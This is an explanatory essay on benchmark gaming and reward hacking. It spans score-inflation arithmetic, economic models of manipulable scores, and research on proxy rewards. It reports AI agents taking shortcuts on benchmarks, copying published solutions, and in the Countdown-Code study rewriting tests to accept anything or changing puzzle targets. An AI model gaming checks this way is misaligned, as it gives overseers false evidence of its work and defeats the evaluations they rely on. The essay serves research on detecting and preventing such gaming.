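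The language-model experiments did use perturbation. Akter and colleagues trained models against a fixed judge and had people label 1,200 pairs of responses. Their headline figures of 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall match the results for the best single combination of task and judge, summarisation with GPT-4. The full system had 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall in the comparison of detector components.

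That system combines the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks how closely the judge's scores correlate with human ratings, and the other detects correct answers with invalid reasoning. Without the stress test, precision fell only to 68.1% and recall to 70.8%, so the test added a few points to a system that already worked fairly well.

The stress test's main weakness is cheating that doesn't depend on format. On its own, it caught 76.4% of format gaming but only 14.2% of confident false statements, 11.7% of flattering agreement and 18.3% of invented citations. Reformatting an answer leaves an invented citation in place. Coding agents would pose the same problem, because a copied repair still works after someone renames the variables. The correlation detector caught 67% to 71% of the cheating that doesn't depend on format, but it needs human ratings for comparison.

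### From cheating rates to inflated scores

None of these designs directly gives the amount by which cheating raised the score on an ordinary benchmark. A cheating rate is only one of the quantities needed to work it out. If every shortcut leads to a pass, the inflation is:

share of tasks with a shortcut × share of shortcuts taken × share of those tasks the agent would otherwise have failed

Suppose an agent takes half the shortcuts available to it, and would otherwise have failed 60% of the tasks where it took one. Its score will be three points too high on a benchmark where 10% of tasks have a shortcut, and 24 points too high where 80% do. CheatBench estimates something close to how often an agent takes available shortcuts, but only for its own tasks. It can't measure how often the agent would have failed without them, because several of its checkers reject every honest answer.

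Akter and colleagues prove a minimum for the gap between a judge's score and true quality, but it is little help here. At a threshold of 0.6, the minimum is 1.5 times the drop from changing content, less an allowance for error. In their example of a gamed summary, that drop was negative, so the minimum was below zero even though people rated the summary about three points lower than the judge did. The proof also assumes that the judge doesn't undervalue the reformatted text.

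A more direct method is to score the same work twice, once with a scorer that is easy to game and once with a robust one. For a coding agent, the first could be a set of tests that the agent can read and edit. The second could use hidden tests with new inputs and a check for copied solutions. The robust scorer will probably be stricter with honest work too, so the evaluator also needs runs in which cheating was impossible. For example, an agent could attempt 100 tasks with the shortcuts open and the same 100 with them closed.

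| | Passes, easy-to-game scorer | Passes, robust scorer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts open | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Shortcuts closed | 60 | 55 | 5 |

With the shortcuts closed, the two scorers differ by five tasks, all because of strictness. Subtracting those five from the 20-task difference in the top row leaves 15 passes that the agent gained by cheating. The score overstated the agent's ability by only ten tasks, because the agent passed 70 on the easy-to-game scorer with the shortcuts open and 60 with them closed. It could have done the other five of those 15 tasks honestly but took the shortcut anyway, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did on Cybench.

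Someone deciding whether to accept the agent's work needs the figure of 15, which comes from scoring the same runs twice and correcting for strictness. The figure of ten is for someone who wants to know what the agent can do, and getting it requires new runs without the shortcuts, such as those Jain carried out on SWE-bench Pro.

Researchers have made both kinds of comparison, but rarely. SpecBench, which Shao and colleagues describe, compares coding agents' results on visible tests with those on held-out tests that require several features to work together. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs themselves but could give a figure for inflation in only five cases, two of which they took from the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench.

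One of the five involved working out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before effects. A method that exploited this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, so nearly all of the higher score came from the shortcut. In another case, a benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission, and the score fell from one to zero once the researchers checked that submissions were valid. The agent may not have cheated to get those marks, so a difference between two scorers can also include grading errors.

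The robust scorer may also miss some cheating, particularly copied solutions. In 53 hand-labelled runs of a science benchmark, the AI judge used by Shao and colleagues detected 29 of the 38 cases in which an agent had copied a published solution. A scorer that relied on this judge would still give credit for about a quarter of the copied answers, so the comparison would understate the inflation. The judge also flagged two of the 12 honest solutions, which would overstate the inflation.

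## A simple model with an adjustable link between cheating and score

An evaluator who audits real systems never sees their true quality, so even a careful audit leaves some doubt. In a simulation, the designer sets each system's true quality (the ground truth) at the start, hides it from the simulated evaluator, and can look it up at the end. The designer can also set the coupling, k, to any value and see how cheating affects the evaluator's choices.

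### Building the simulation

The smallest useful version has five steps.

1. For each of many systems, draw a true quality, Q, from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance 1.
2. Give each system a level of cheating, G, with the same mean and variance and a correlation of r with quality. The formula G = rQ + √(1 − r²)Z does this, where Z is a separate random draw.
3. Draw an error for each system, with mean zero and variance 0.25.
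4. Calculate the score, S = Q + kG + error.
5. Select the tenth of systems with the highest scores, then look up their average true quality.

A G of zero represents the average amount of cheating, so a system with a G of −1 cheats less than most. The model leaves out this average amount, which would raise every score equally.

Validity is the correlation between score and true quality across the systems. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The covariance of S and Q is 1 from quality itself plus kr from cheating, and the error adds nothing. The standard deviation of Q is 1, and the variance of S is 1 + k² + 2kr + 0.25. Therefore:

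validity = (1 + kr) / √(1 + k² + 2kr + 0.25)

The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The true quality of the selected systems therefore averages 1.755 times the validity.

### Two worlds with the same scores

In a clean world, k is zero and cheating does not raise the score. In a gamed world, k is 1, and r is −0.5, which means weaker systems tend to cheat more. The figures below are calculated from the formula and do not describe any real group of systems.

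| | Clean world | Gamed world |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the scores | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average score of the selected tenth | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Validity | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Average true quality of the selected tenth | 1.57 | 0.78 |

The evaluator sees the same bell curve of scores in both worlds, with the same average and cutoff for the top tenth. Cheating by itself would add 1 to the variance of the scores, but the weak systems cheat more and catch up with the strong ones, which subtracts 1.

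In the clean world, the selected systems score 0.39 above their true quality because the evaluator has picked some lucky ones. In the gamed world the gap is 1.18, with 0.39 from luck, as before, and 0.78 from cheating. Stricter selection doesn't make up for this. An evaluator in the gamed world would have to select only the top six systems in 10,000 to match the average quality of the top tenth in the clean world.

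These are only two of many cases in which a chart of the scores would look the same. The variance of the scores stays at 1.25 whenever r equals −k/2, but validity changes. With k at 0.5 and r at −0.25, validity is 0.78. With k at 2 and r at −1, it is −0.89, because the score has become −Q + error, which reverses the ranking.

A second test can distinguish the clean world from the gamed one. If luck affects its scores as much as it affects the original scores, and cheating does not affect them, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.8 in the clean world and 0.4 in the gamed one. Klein and colleagues found a more extreme version of this pattern in Texas, where schools' results on the state maths test were almost unrelated to their results on another maths test.

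### Who cheats most

The sign of r depends on whether strong or weak systems cheat more. Chicago is an example of a negative r, since suspected cheating was concentrated in low-achieving classes. ImpossibleBench suggests a positive r, because the more capable models generally cheated more often. The next table keeps k at 1 and changes only r.

| r | Validity | Average true quality of the selected tenth |
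|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.66 |

An evaluator who knew exactly how much cheating raised scores, but not which systems cheated, could still badly misjudge the average quality of the selected systems. In the table, that average varies more than sixfold while k stays the same.

In the bottom row, validity is higher than in the clean world. When the best systems also cheat the most, cheating widens the differences between their scores, so luck matters less by comparison. The ranking improves, but the scores become very misleading, with the selected tenth averaging 3.53, more than twice their true quality. The inflated scores should concern an evaluator who has to decide whether a system meets a fixed safety standard, though they may not concern one who only has to choose the best systems.

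### Cheating that responds to the stakes

In this simulation, a system's level of cheating is fixed. Real people cheat more when more depends on the score, as Chicago's teachers did once low scores could put a school on probation. Frankel and Kartik's 2019 paper *Muddled Information* models that response.

In the model, a person's natural action is what they would do if nobody were judging, and their gaming ability determines how hard it is for them to raise their visible action above that level. An observer sees only the visible action and tries to infer the natural action from it. People want the observer to think highly of them, and the stakes are how much they care about this.

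Frankel and Kartik (2019) use a simple version of this in a later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. The evaluator rewards people according to their scores, and each extra point brings an extra reward of w, the weight on the score. Adding b points by gaming costs b²/(2mg), where g is the person's gaming ability and m reflects how easy the score is to manipulate, or how high the stakes are. The next point always costs more than the last. People stop when its cost, b/(mg), equals the reward, w, so they add mwg points:

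score = Q + mwg

This is the simulation's equation without the error, with gaming ability in place of G and mw in place of k. Higher stakes make people game more, not more effectively, but the arithmetic is the same because only the product of k and G affects the score.

Web search illustrates why higher stakes make the action more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. A page may rank highly because it is relevant or because its owner is good at search engine optimisation, which means designing pages to rank highly. As a high rank becomes more valuable, skilled owners gain a larger advantage, and their skill accounts for more of the difference between pages.

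Even an evaluator who knows all this can't remove the effect of gaming from the scores, because subtracting the average amount of gaming overcorrects people who gamed little and undercorrects those who gamed a lot.

The evaluator's response to gaming reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose quality and gaming ability both have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, and m is 1. Before anyone games, a point of score means a point of quality, so the evaluator sets the weight w at 1. People respond by gaming, and the weight that best fits the new data is only 0.5. At that weight people game less, so the best fit rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.61, then rises to 0.73. The weight eventually settles at about 0.68, which Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point because the weight the evaluator uses is also the one that best fits the resulting data.

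Validity at the fixed point is 0.83. If the stakes are four times as high, the weight the evaluator puts on the score settles at 0.34, half its previous value, and validity falls to 0.59. People game the score twice as heavily because the stakes rose by more than the weight fell.

More observers can have the same effect as higher stakes. Frankel and Kartik show that letting more people see an action can make it less informative to those who already relied on it. For instance, if landlords start checking credit scores, borrowers have another reason to manage their scores, and a bank may learn less from those scores.

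### When higher stakes do less harm

The result depends on people gaming unequally. If everyone has the same gaming ability, everyone adds the same number of points, and the evaluator can subtract those points to recover true quality exactly. Frankel and Kartik note an exception when scores have a maximum. If gaming pushes many people to full marks, the evaluator can't tell them apart even if they all gamed equally.

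A little gaming can raise validity, the correlation between score and quality, if luck affects the score and better systems game more. Without luck, more gaming always lowers validity unless r is exactly 1 or −1. At an r of 0.5 and the simulation's error variance of 0.25, validity rises from 0.894 to 0.901 as k goes from zero to 0.17, and then falls. That gain is too small to matter much, but it grows as r approaches 1.

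If the worst performers are the best at gaming, very high stakes can make a high score a sign of low quality. With an r of −0.5 and no luck, validity falls to zero when k reaches 2 and is negative beyond that. Frankel and Kartik think a negative r is plausible for online shops, because sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. An evaluator who knew that validity had turned negative could choose the lowest scorers, but one who didn't know would do better to choose at random than to trust the ranking.

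The most important condition is that the evaluator wants to know the natural action, but employers and universities may also value whatever makes someone good at preparing for a test. When the Brazilian exam in *Stakes and Signals* became an entrance test, the score gap between private and public school students grew by about 10%, but the correlation between scores and university outcomes, such as staying enrolled and graduating, rose by roughly 10% to 30%.

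The correlation also rose among students on the same university courses, which suggests that the rise was not simply due to high scores getting students into better universities, where they were more likely to graduate. Private-school students improved on a wide range of skills that schools and universities teach, and they tended to improve most on those that best predicted university results. If gaming ability is partly the capacity to learn new material, a score that reflects more of it should predict graduation better. The wage data came too early in the students' careers to show whether the same is true of earnings.

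### Why an evaluator may gain by underusing the score

At a weight of 0.68, the evaluator makes the best possible use of the scores it receives. Frankel and Kartik prove that the evaluator can do better by committing to a lower weight in advance, because people then game less and the scores become more informative. In their example, the best weight to commit to is 0.59.

The table splits the evaluator's average squared error in judging quality into two parts. The first is the error that remains even if the evaluator makes the best use of the scores, because gaming has made them less informative about quality. The second is the extra error from giving the scores the wrong weight. The weights of 0.59 and 0.68 are Frankel and Kartik's, and the other figures follow from their formula.

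| Weight on the score | Validity | Error from blurred scores | Error from the wrong weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An evaluator who treats every point as a real gain does no better than one who ignores the scores. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts the total error by about 9%.

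This works because the weight at the fixed point is already the best one for the data, so lowering it slightly adds little error, while gaming falls in proportion to the change in weight. Lowering the weight by 0.01 reduces the error from blurred scores by about 0.0064 and adds only 0.0004 from using the wrong weight. Once the weight is below 0.59, lowering it further loses more information than it gains.

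The commitment is hard to keep. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best weight to put on their scores is 0.74, so the evaluator will be tempted to switch. If people expect the switch, they will game more from the start.

Competition makes commitment harder. A search engine that dominates its market can choose to give less weight to the parts of a page owners can easily manipulate. But a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to rivals that used them fully, so a competitive market tends towards the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik suggest that more competition between colleges could make admissions decisions less accurate. Their model implies that a government could improve accuracy by making every college give test scores less weight.

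The gain from commitment is largest in some cases where gaming ability and quality are strongly negatively correlated. Frankel and Kartik find an extreme case in which the fixed point is almost useless and the best weight recovers quality almost perfectly. The best weight can then be above 1, because if weak performers game a little more than strong ones, the scores bunch together and the evaluator has to spread them out again. The best weight is still always lower than the weight at any positive fixed point.

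The advice reverses if the evaluator cares enough about gaming ability itself, and the evaluator should then give the score more weight than the data justify. With m at 1 and the two traits uncorrelated, this happens when gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the evaluator wants to measure. The advice can also reverse if the effort put into raising the score is itself useful, as when a firm assigns work by past output and also wants the output.

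Frankel and Kartik consider only rules in which the reward rises in a straight line with the score. In slides on the paper (2020), they say that other rules can typically do better, though straight-line rules are simpler and easier to commit to. The 9% saving is therefore specific to one example and one type of rule.

Giving a score less weight is different from refusing to look at it. In *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025) examine American colleges that let applicants decide whether to submit test scores. They show that, under a broad set of assumptions, a college never does worse by requiring scores, since it can choose how much weight to give them. The assumptions allow test preparation to be cheaper for some applicants than for others. But the college must be able to commit to how it will use the scores, and a college that can't may have a reason not to look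 at them.

An evaluator with several measures can also shift weight between them. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), Ian Ball studies an intermediary, such as a credit-rating company, that combines several features of a person into one score. The most accurate score gives some features less weight than the data justify, to discourage people from distorting them, and gives others more weight to keep the score correct on average. In credit scoring, Frankel and Kartik suggest relying relatively more on the length of someone's credit history and less on the share of their available credit they are using, if the length is harder to manipulate.

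### Does effort move the score and the quality together?

An ice-cream shop makes more money on hot days, so temperature correlates strongly with its profit. But a bonus tied to the temperature wouldn't help the business, because the manager can't make the day hotter by working harder. A manager who can reach the thermometer might heat it to raise the reading and earn the bonus.

The economist George Baker studied this problem in employment contracts. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that employees generally have imperfect incentives when their pay depends on something other than the employer's real objective, even if they don't mind risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) described performance measures by two properties. Distortion is the mismatch between the effort that raises the measure and the effort that creates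 value. Risk is the movement in the measure that the employee can't control.

A small example shows why correlation is a poor guide to distortion. Employees can both do honest work and game the measure. A unit of honest work adds one point to both the score and the value to the employer, while a unit of gaming adds k points to the score and nothing to the value. Each activity gets harder the more an employee does of it, and an amount a of either takes effort equivalent to a²/2 in pay. If the employer pays w per point, each employee does w units of honest work and kw units of gaming. The value rises by w, and the score rises by (1 + k²)w.

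Only half of the rise in the score is real when k is 1, and only a fifth when k is 2. Suppose the employees differ in natural ability but all respond to the bonus in the same way. Every employee's score rises by the same amount, and the value each one produces rises by a smaller amount that is also the same for everyone. The correlation between score and value across employees is therefore exactly 1 both before and after the bonus. The employer can still tell who the best employees are, even though all employees now spend half their effort on gaming when k is 1.

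A measure can also have a low correlation with value and no distortion. If value has a variance of 1 across employees and luck adds a variance of 3 to the score, value and the score correlate at only 0.5. As long as gaming can't raise the score, a bonus will still encourage only honest work. The employees bear more risk, which the employer can reduce by averaging their scores over a longer period, though averaging doesn't reduce distortion.

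Distortion is another reason to weaken the link between score and reward. The employer in the example lowers the weight w so that people waste less effort, while Frankel and Kartik's evaluator does so to learn more about who is good. Value minus the cost of effort is greatest when w is 1/(1 + k²), or 0.5 when k is 1. In that case, the net benefit is still only half what it would be if gaming were impossible.

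The designer of a simulation can therefore test whether a score picks the right systems by comparing scores with the ground truth at a single point in time. But to find out what rewarding the score will do, the designer has to increase the reward and record how much the score and the true quality each rise. With k at 1 in the employee example, quality rises half as much as the score at every level of reward, which the designer could not tell from the perfect correlation.

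## Training simulations with a visible score and a hidden true reward

Researchers who train an AI system in a simulation can increase the pressure to raise the score and track the true quality at the same time, whereas an employer who raises a bonus usually sees only how the score changes. The researchers use reinforcement learning, in which the system practises and receives a reward, a number that rates what it did. The system's policy is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation.

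The system trains on a proxy reward, which represents the score, S. The researchers also calculate a true reward, which represents true quality, Q, but they never use it in training. They can therefore measure the proxy gap at every stage. Gaming the proxy reward is called reward hacking.

### A car that stops on the slip road

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied several such cases in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Later researchers have reused their tests, including Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). In one test, the system drives a few of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The true reward is higher when journeys are shorter. The proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars, which is a sensible choice because, given how people drive, fast traffic normally means short journeys.

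A system trained to maximize average speed learns to keep its car stopped on the slip road. The cars behind it are stuck, but the cars on the motorway no longer have to let anyone in, so the average speed rises. The true reward keeps falling while the stuck drivers wait.

In a second test, the system sets lockdown rules during a simulated pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political damage the rules cause. In a third, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy gives more weight to the price of the insulin than to the patient's health. In all of these tests, the researchers choose the two rewards but do not set the coupling, k. The system finds behaviour for which the two rewards differ.

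### A large model in place of human judges

Developers of chatbots often train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Checking whether people do prefer the resulting answers takes many human ratings. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

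They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot itself changes. The researchers measured the pressure by KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. Picking the best of 1,000 answers moves it by about 6 units, and picking the best of 60,000 moves it by about 10. With d as the square root of this distance, the gold score followed these curves:

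best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly further optimization reverses them. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, for example, best-of-n selection raises the gold score by at most 0.8, at a d of 2 (the best of about 150 answers). At a d of 4, the gain is back to zero. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to an n of 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

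Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent error, and both follow bell curves, a fixed share of every proxy gain is real. With an error variance of 0.25, as in the clean world of the simple simulation, that share is 80%. Cheating with a fixed coupling can't explain the fall either. When quality, cheating and error all follow bell curves, expected quality is a straight-line function of the score, so it can't rise and then fall. To reproduce these curves, a simulation needs a link between score and quality that changes as the pressure grows.

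Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Larger proxies and more training data both delayed the fall, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger chatbot barely changed the gap between the two scores. A common safeguard, subtracting a penalty as the chatbot moves away from its original version, worked like stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original, and it widened the gap. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

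They could not find a neat rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score each proxy could produce rose linearly with √(log M). The fit was very close, but log M without the square root fit almost as well, and slightly better in two of the tests with noisy labels.

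Under either formula, more data improves safety only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, 500 times as many, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let a chatbot move further from its starting point only in step with the logarithm of M. They tested this by selecting and reweighting finished answers, and left tests with actual policy training to future work.

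### Hacking as a fall below the starting point

To determine when hacking begins on a curve that rises and then falls, Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained system with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. Their definition of hacking has two parts.

A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. This correlation, r, is the proxy's validity, measured before any optimisation. The requirement excludes rewards that nobody would call proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, which would produce terrible behaviour if used for training.

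Second, hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Joar Skalse and colleagues had earlier looked for proxies that no policy could hack, and found almost none except rescaled versions of the true reward. Laidlaw's definition allows the two rewards to disagree wildly in situations the reference policy never reaches. For example, average speed qualifies as a proxy for short journey times because human drivers almost never park on a slip road, where the two measures would disagree.

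The second part of the definition excludes any case where the true reward rises, however slightly. A policy that raises the proxy by two standard deviations and the true reward by a tenth of one does not count as hacking, although 95% of the apparent gain is false. The Texas reading gains would not count either, since scores rose on both the state test and NAEP. The definition identifies cases where optimising the proxy was worse than leaving the system alone, which matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the optimised policy. An evaluator who wants to know how much of a gain is real also needs the size of the gap between the proxy and true gains.

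### How much true gain a proxy gain guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a minimum for the true gain. The proof measures both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and splits the proxy into two parts:

proxy = r × true reward + remainder

Under the reference policy, the remainder has an average of zero, a variance of 1 − r², and no correlation with the true reward. It is everything in the proxy that does not follow the true reward, including any loophole. A new policy's gains must obey the same equation:

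proxy gain = r × true gain + change in the remainder

Bounding the true gain therefore requires knowing how much the new policy could have raised the remainder, which depends on how differently it behaves from the reference policy. The chi-squared distance, X, measures this difference. Let w be how often the new policy produces a given situation and action, divided by how often the reference policy does. X is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. If two situations are equally common under the reference policy and the new policy shifts them to 75% and 25%, X is 0.25. If the new policy produces only the first, X is 1.

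The change in the remainder is the average of the remainder times (w − 1). By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), it can't exceed the product of their typical sizes, which is √((1 − r²)X). Putting this worst case into the equation gives:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)X)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.5. If X is 0.25, at most 0.3 of that 0.5 could have come from the remainder, so the true gain is at least 0.25. If X is 1, up to 0.6 could have come from the remainder, so the lower bound on the true gain is −0.125 and the true reward may have fallen.

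The formula quantifies Koretz's warning about gains made under pressure, and it shows that a high correlation protects poorly against rare exploits. Suppose a behaviour makes up one action in 1,000 under the reference policy and one in ten under the new one, while all other actions keep their relative frequencies. X is then about 9.8. Even if r is 0.99, a proxy gain of up to 0.44 standard deviations could be entirely false. If the new policy does something that the reference policy never does, X is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing.

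An evaluator can estimate r without knowing the true reward everywhere, using trustworthy ratings of a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The evaluator can calculate X by comparing how the two policies behave. But a minimum below zero is not evidence of hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which a policy improves both rewards although the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement.

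### Training with the guarantee

The formula also suggests training the system to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √X, instead of the proxy alone. The usual penalty for chatbots is the KL divergence between the actions the trained and reference policies would choose. This can miss important changes when actions have lasting effects. In the insulin test, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time, so that each dose is close to what the reference policy would give, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. X covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. It also grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare behaviour becomes common.

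Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in the three tests from Pan's group, a chatbot test modelled on Gao's, and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes and can raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appear watered from there. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2.

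| Test | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with usual penalty | Proxy with chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

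Policies trained on the proxy alone ended with a lower true reward than the reference policy every time. The chi-squared penalty prevented this and did best among the proxy-trained policies in the table. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tests, but only 11% in the pandemic test. Staying close to the reference policy is safe, but it gives up most of the benefit if the best policy is very different.

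These results make both penalties look better than they would in practice. Training did not use the true reward, but the researchers used it to choose the best penalty strength, and so which trained policy to report. A developer would have to guess the strength, and a wrong guess can make the result much worse. In the traffic test, a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54,350, almost as bad as with no penalty. In the insulin test, five times the best strength gave −113,300, which is worse than the reference policy.

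### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep Laidlaw's definition but change what the system trains for. Many different true rewards could have a correlation of r with the same proxy. Their method works out which of these would be worst for the current policy, improves the policy against that one, and repeats. The worst case has an exact formula, which gives a new minimum in the same units:

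true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(X − proxy gain²))

This minimum is never lower than Laidlaw's. When r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.5 and X is 0.25, this minimum is 0.40 and Laidlaw's is 0.25. A proxy gain of 0.5 is the largest possible at that X, and the only way to reach it is to shift behaviour exactly in line with the proxy, which leaves no room to favour the remainder. When X is 1, with the other values unchanged, the two minimums are almost the same, at −0.12 and −0.125.

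The two formulas also cross zero at the same point, where X is about 0.69 in this example. The newer formula can guarantee a larger improvement, but only when the older one also guarantees some improvement. Its practical value therefore depends on whether it leads to better policies.

In the experiments, the new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw's and was competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is weak evidence because the method trains for the worst case. A broader check on the traffic and pandemic tests is more persuasive. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, and policies trained with the new method had the highest average reward and the least variation over a wide range of correlations.

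Part of the advantage came from measuring the distance better. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how unusual a policy's behaviour is, and Liu and colleagues found that the original method had trained this network too little. The original method's policies strayed into situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the network for longer greatly reduced the straying and improved the worst-case results, even with Laidlaw's objective. When policies still strayed, Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the rewards they reported and listed how much the policies strayed separately. Leaving them out is reasonable because the formula doesn't apply in those situations, but unforeseen exploits are also most likely there.

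Liu and colleagues chose r without using the true reward. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when the real correlation is unknown.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This assumption rules out absurd rewards, and a designer can see from the worst-case weights which feature a policy is neglecting. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature the designer had left out, as the pandemic proxy leaves out political cost.

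Both methods limit the damage from the proxy's flaws without correcting them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method for correcting them. The method trains a policy on the proxy, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and the reference policy's, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy. When the proxy has ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse behaviour and leave the reward for the better one unchanged. It then retrains the policy and collects more preferences.

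On tests from Pan's group, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed far fewer preferences. The preferences provide a second measurement where the policy is exploiting the visible score. But a formula generated the preferences in these experiments, and people comparing two traffic patterns might miss the cars stuck on the slip road.

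### Arithmetic with an editable test

A large reward model may misjudge the true reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with an exact answer. The system gets a few numbers and must combine all of them with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution. The true reward is 1 if the solution works for the original numbers and target. A run counts as hacked if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

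In one puzzle, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. After three failed attempts, a model changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Another model given the same puzzle rewrote the test to accept anything.

Of eight small open models trained with reinforcement learning on the proxy, only two learned to hack it. The others got better at arithmetic, so an imperfect proxy doesn't always corrupt training, even when it has an obvious loophole.

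The results changed when the models were first trained on worked examples. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 examples, and the researchers kept those that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of the examples they kept were hacks. After this training, the models still almost never hacked, but several began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two reached hacking rates above 96% in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, never began hacking.

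In this task, the proxy gap equals the share of hacked runs, so nobody has to judge transcripts or guess what a cheated pass was worth. But the true reward measures the work a model did, not what it could have done. Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of its runs, so it solved at most about 4% of the puzzles honestly. The contaminated training had taught it not to attempt the puzzles honestly, since it solved about 78% when the researchers removed the hacked examples and repeated the same training.

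Removing those examples worked best, but it requires checking the true answer for every example. Reducing the reward for a hacked pass, for instance from 1 to 0.25, kept hacking below 20% while honest performance recovered. A prompt that banned changing the test also reduced hacking, but honest performance settled near 40% with a mild ban and fell to zero with a strict one. The Cybench audit, by contrast, found more clean passes after a strict warning. That warning was given to models that had already been trained, whereas these models were trained with the ban in their prompts.

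*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same puzzles but increases the share of bad examples to 10%. Training on the proxy alone quickly produced hacking. The paper's method adds a second reward, learned from the examples, for behaviour that resembles them. Models trained on both rewards hacked very little and were nearly as accurate as models trained on the true reward. According to the paper, the method depends on examples that mostly show good behaviour.

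### When the true reward is wrong too

Outside arithmetic, the "true" reward is usually another proxy. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work. They measure how far a proxy drifts from the gold model, which stands in for the true reward, but not how far the gold model drifts from what people want. They also point out that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident answers, both scores rise when a chatbot becomes more confident, and the experiment records an improvement. The gap between the scores then understates the problem.

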